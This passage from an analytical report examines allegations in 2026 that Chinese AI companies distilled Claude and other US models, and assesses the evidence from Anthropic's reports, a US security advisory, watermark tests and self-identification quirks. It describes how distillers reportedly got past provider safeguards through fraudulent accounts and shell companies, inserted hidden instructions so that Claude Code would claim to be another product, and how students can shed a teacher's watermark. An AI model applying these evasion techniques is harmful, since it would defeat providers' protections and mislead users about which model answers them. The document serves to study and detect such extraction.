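DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The other two companies are SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

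These totals don't show how many exchanges became training examples. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it to help build software for developing models. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

The September report contains stronger evidence of training than the February statement. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so its requests showed what it was doing with the text. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it identified those versions, and it reports no test of the Qwen models.

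Outsiders can't check most of this. In the same report, Anthropic lists web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, and other companies can compare these with their own records, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the American policy group SCSP, accepts that distillation is a serious problem but describes Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

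### When the student's answers are really the teacher's

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. It says DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through certain programming tools. This affects any attempt to test the accused models from outside, because some of the replies may come from Claude.

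An investigator who sent questions to such a service might receive answers written by Claude. Every test of style would then find a close match, even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's text. Ko and colleagues assigned 85% of the texts from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude's family, but that result means little unless Kimi itself wrote the texts. When a model's weights are public, investigators can avoid this problem by running the model on their own computers.

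Evidence from customer records is most useful when combined with evidence from the models. Suppose the records alone make the odds of distillation 10 to 1. A positive result from SCOUT, a teacher-identification method, would raise them to 65 to 1, using the cautious estimate that such a result on mathematics multiplies the odds by 6.5. If the odds were 1 to 10 before the test, the same result would leave the probability of distillation at only 39%. Nobody has published both kinds of evidence for the same accusation.

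### The security agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies, in a joint advisory, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning no later than the end of 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The agencies' warning signs are again features of accounts and requests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

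The agencies go further than Anthropic by listing which American models each company distilled. Some of these details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed, so most of the list can't explain how DeepSeek made the original R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until September 2025, after the stated period. DeepSeek later published updated versions of R1 and V3, so the list may refer to those.

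The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Training on its output requires no fraudulent accounts, so its inclusion suggests that the list doesn't separate permitted distillation from the kind the agencies condemn.

The agencies' account also differs from Anthropic's on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of text from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't mention this. It says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, a different group of Claude models. It describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and says that Zhipu gave up. The agencies may have had other sources, such as the cloud companies that also provide Claude, but they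 don't identify any.

Five companies appear in both Anthropic's September report and the advisory. This overlap is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would provide, because the agencies appear to have relied partly on the industry's disclosures. For instance, MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours appears in both Anthropic's February statement and the advisory. But the agencies must also have had other information, because Anthropic can't see the requests sent to GPT, Gemini or Grok.

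### Developers who named their teacher

Some researchers have publicly described their own distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November 2026 article, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

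Anyone can read these papers, so they are better evidence of distillation than a count of exchanges that only the accuser can check. But they describe particular research projects and don't show how a company trained its main commercial models. They could also help test methods for identifying a teacher, because they document students with known teachers.

### Replies from China

The Chinese government gave its first direct response after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The spokesperson also cited the very short time between the releases of leading American and Chinese models.

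The complaint about evidence was fair in July, when American officials had published very little about Kimi K3. The argument about timing is weaker. A short interval limits how much text a company can collect from the newest model, but student models in Rawat and colleagues' experiments picked up recognisable habits from about 1,000 replies, and developers can add such replies late in training.

After the September advisory, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A company facing possible sanctions has reasons not to discuss its training data whether or not it did anything wrong, so their silence isn't evidence either way.

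In private, Chinese officials took a less absolute position. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no specific commitments.

### How much did distillation contribute?

A company can distil another's model without gaining much from it. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

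Benchmark scores can't settle this, as SCSP acknowledges. In its chart, which uses an index of more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the earliest alleged campaigns to late 2024 and several others to 2025, so the gap widened during a period of alleged heavy distillation. That doesn't fit the idea that distillation alone closes the gap, but American models were also improving, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

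Results for Kimi K3 are equally ambiguous. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese companies advance only by distilling American models. But a distilled model can overtake its teacher on one task with further training, so a high score doesn't rule out distillation. British and American government researchers found Kimi K3 well behind other leading models in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A model distilled from Fable might well have this weakness, because Fable's safeguards restrict what it will write about hacking, but so might a model whose developers had concentrated on other skills.

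The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the text generated by American models, which only the accused companies could do. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rougher test. EconoTimes reports that early results suggested they reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should now widen. But the United States tightened its restrictions on chips for Chinese companies in November, which could also widen the gap, and companies that lose access to Claude can turn to other models.

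### The "watermarks" on Chinese models

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the one prominent claim about evidence in the Chinese models themselves. On 21 July he told Fox Business that the United States was "finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk and a Reuters story in The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, both quote him, but neither reports which models he meant, how anyone had tested them, or what the results were.

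Other public statements that week didn't supply the missing evidence. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable but didn't say how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. Axios reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

Bessent may have used "watermark" loosely, to mean a habit of style or a model calling itself Claude, rather than a signal that the teacher's developer planted. The strength of the evidence depends on which he meant, because only a planted signal has a known probability of appearing by chance. Google has published the design of one such signal, a watermark for text from its Gemini models.

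### How a planted mark works

One common method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), makes a model slightly more likely to use some words than others. The developer chooses a random number as a secret key. Before the model writes each token, a program uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then raises the probability of every green token slightly. After "the results", for example, "suggest" might be green and "indicate" red, but the division would be different after other words.

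Readers notice nothing, because both words are acceptable. Over a long text, however, noticeably more than half of the tokens are green. A student trained on enough of this text learns to write "suggest" after "the results" slightly more often, and picks up thousands of similar preferences. The developer can then ask the student to write new text and count the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens and G the number that are green, the test statistic is

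z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a suspect model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 520 are green. Then z is 1.26 and the p-value is about 0.10, so the result could easily be chance. If it writes 10,000 tokens and 5,200 are green, the proportion is the same but z is 4 and the p-value is about 0.00003.

The chance rate is one half because the developer chose the key at random. Shared training data can make two models prefer the same words, but it can't make those words green under a key that wasn't used to produce the data. The training-order test has the same advantage because the developer shuffles the data at random.

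The formula treats tokens as independent, so the developer has to allow for repetition. If the suspect model writes "the results suggest" a hundred times, that should count as one coincidence. A simple fix is to count each combination of a token and its preceding words only once. The developer also has to choose the key before running the test, because someone who tried 30,000 keys on an unrelated model would expect to find about one with a p-value as low as 0.00003.

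### Tests of planted marks

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether students inherit such marks. With the student's weights, investigators could detect the mark with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the student's training text came from the marked model. The test needs more marked text or more queries when investigators have only the student's answers.

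Sander and colleagues later used the same idea to check whether models had trained on test questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), they had a model rewrite the questions with a watermark, then trained new models on them. They detected the watermark with a p-value of about 0.001 in a model whose score on one test had risen five percentage points from seeing the questions.

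A model with no detectable watermark may still have been distilled from a watermarked teacher. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a student could gain a teacher's skills without keeping its watermark. Further training on other text can also weaken the watermark.

A detected mark shows that the suspect model was trained on the teacher's text, but not how its developer obtained that text. People publish chatbot answers on websites, and a developer who collects web pages will collect some of them. If the provider uses a separate key for accounts it already suspects, a mark from that key would show that the text came from those accounts, either directly or through somebody who had bought or copied it. This would fit the agencies' advice that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, although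 TNW points out that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers. A mark that only changes the choice between equally good words would do less harm.

A provider that planted no mark may still be able to run a test with a known chance rate if it has kept the replies it sent. For each suspicious request, it would have the same version of its model write a second reply with the same settings, and keep that reply private. It would then check to which of the two replies the suspect model assigns a higher probability. If the suspect never trained on the sent replies, either reply is equally likely to score higher. If the sent reply scored higher in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, z would again be 4. The test needs the suspect's probabilities, which are available for any model with public weights. Neither of Anthropic's two documents reports such a test.

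### Models that call themselves Claude

Some people have treated a model's false claims about its identity as evidence of distillation. In March 2026, China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* discussed Kimi's tendency to introduce itself as Claude. This looks like a rare trait, since there seems to be no reason for an independently developed model to give the name of another company's model.

A model can call itself ChatGPT or Claude for ordinary reasons. Public web pages contain many conversations in which an assistant says that it is one of them. If a developer doesn't train its model to give its own name, the model may continue "I am" with a name that is common in those conversations. The same problem of shared training data complicated the evidence about Llama 3-V.

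The user's software can also change the answer. Programs often send a model hidden instructions before the user's question, and these may include a name for the model to use. The agencies claim that MiniMax inserted instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify itself as a MiniMax product. If a company is secretly forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot, an answer that names Claude as its source may be correct.

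Calling itself Claude may be only weak evidence that a model was distilled from Claude, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose 20% of unrelated models sometimes call themselves Claude when tested in the same way, and 50% of models distilled from Claude do, because the developers of the rest removed the name from the training text. The trait then multiplies the odds of distillation by only 2.5. If 1% of unrelated models did it, the factor would be 50. An investigator would therefore have to measure the rate in recent models from many developers, running their published weights without hidden instructions.

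Screenshots can't establish that rate, because people share surprising answers and not ordinary ones. If a model calls itself Claude once in every thousand replies and 100,000 people ask its name, about a hundred of them could post a screenshot of it doing so. Together, those screenshots would be evidence of one trait in one model. The absence of the trait is even less informative, since a developer can delete every mention of Claude from the replies before training on them.
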